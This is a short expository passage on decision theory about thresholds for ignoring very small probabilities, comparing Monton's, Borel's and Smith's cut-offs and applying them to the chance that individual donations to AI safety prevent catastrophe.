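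Bradley Monton prefers to ignore very small chances. His personal cut-off is about one in two quadrillion, while the mathematician Émile Borel suggested one in a million. The main difficulty is that the result depends on how people divide up the possibilities. An analyst using Borel's cut-off would ignore a 1% chance of catastrophe if they split it into 20,000 equally likely routes. In *Bounding the Long Tail*, Razdan describes a version by the philosopher Nicholas Smith in which the cut-off varies but never exceeds the probability of the most likely outcome. This prevents people from ignoring every possibility, but it doesn't determine which division to use.

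The same problem affects donations to AI safety. The philosophers Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill suggest that $1 billion of well-chosen spending has at least a one in 100,000 chance of preventing an AI catastrophe. If each dollar helps equally, a gift of $1,000 has a one in 100 billion chance. Under Borel's cut-off, each donor should ignore that chance, but a million such donors acting together should take their combined chance seriously. Under Monton's cut-off, both chances count, unless doubts about the estimate lower the single donor's chance by a factor of 20,000.
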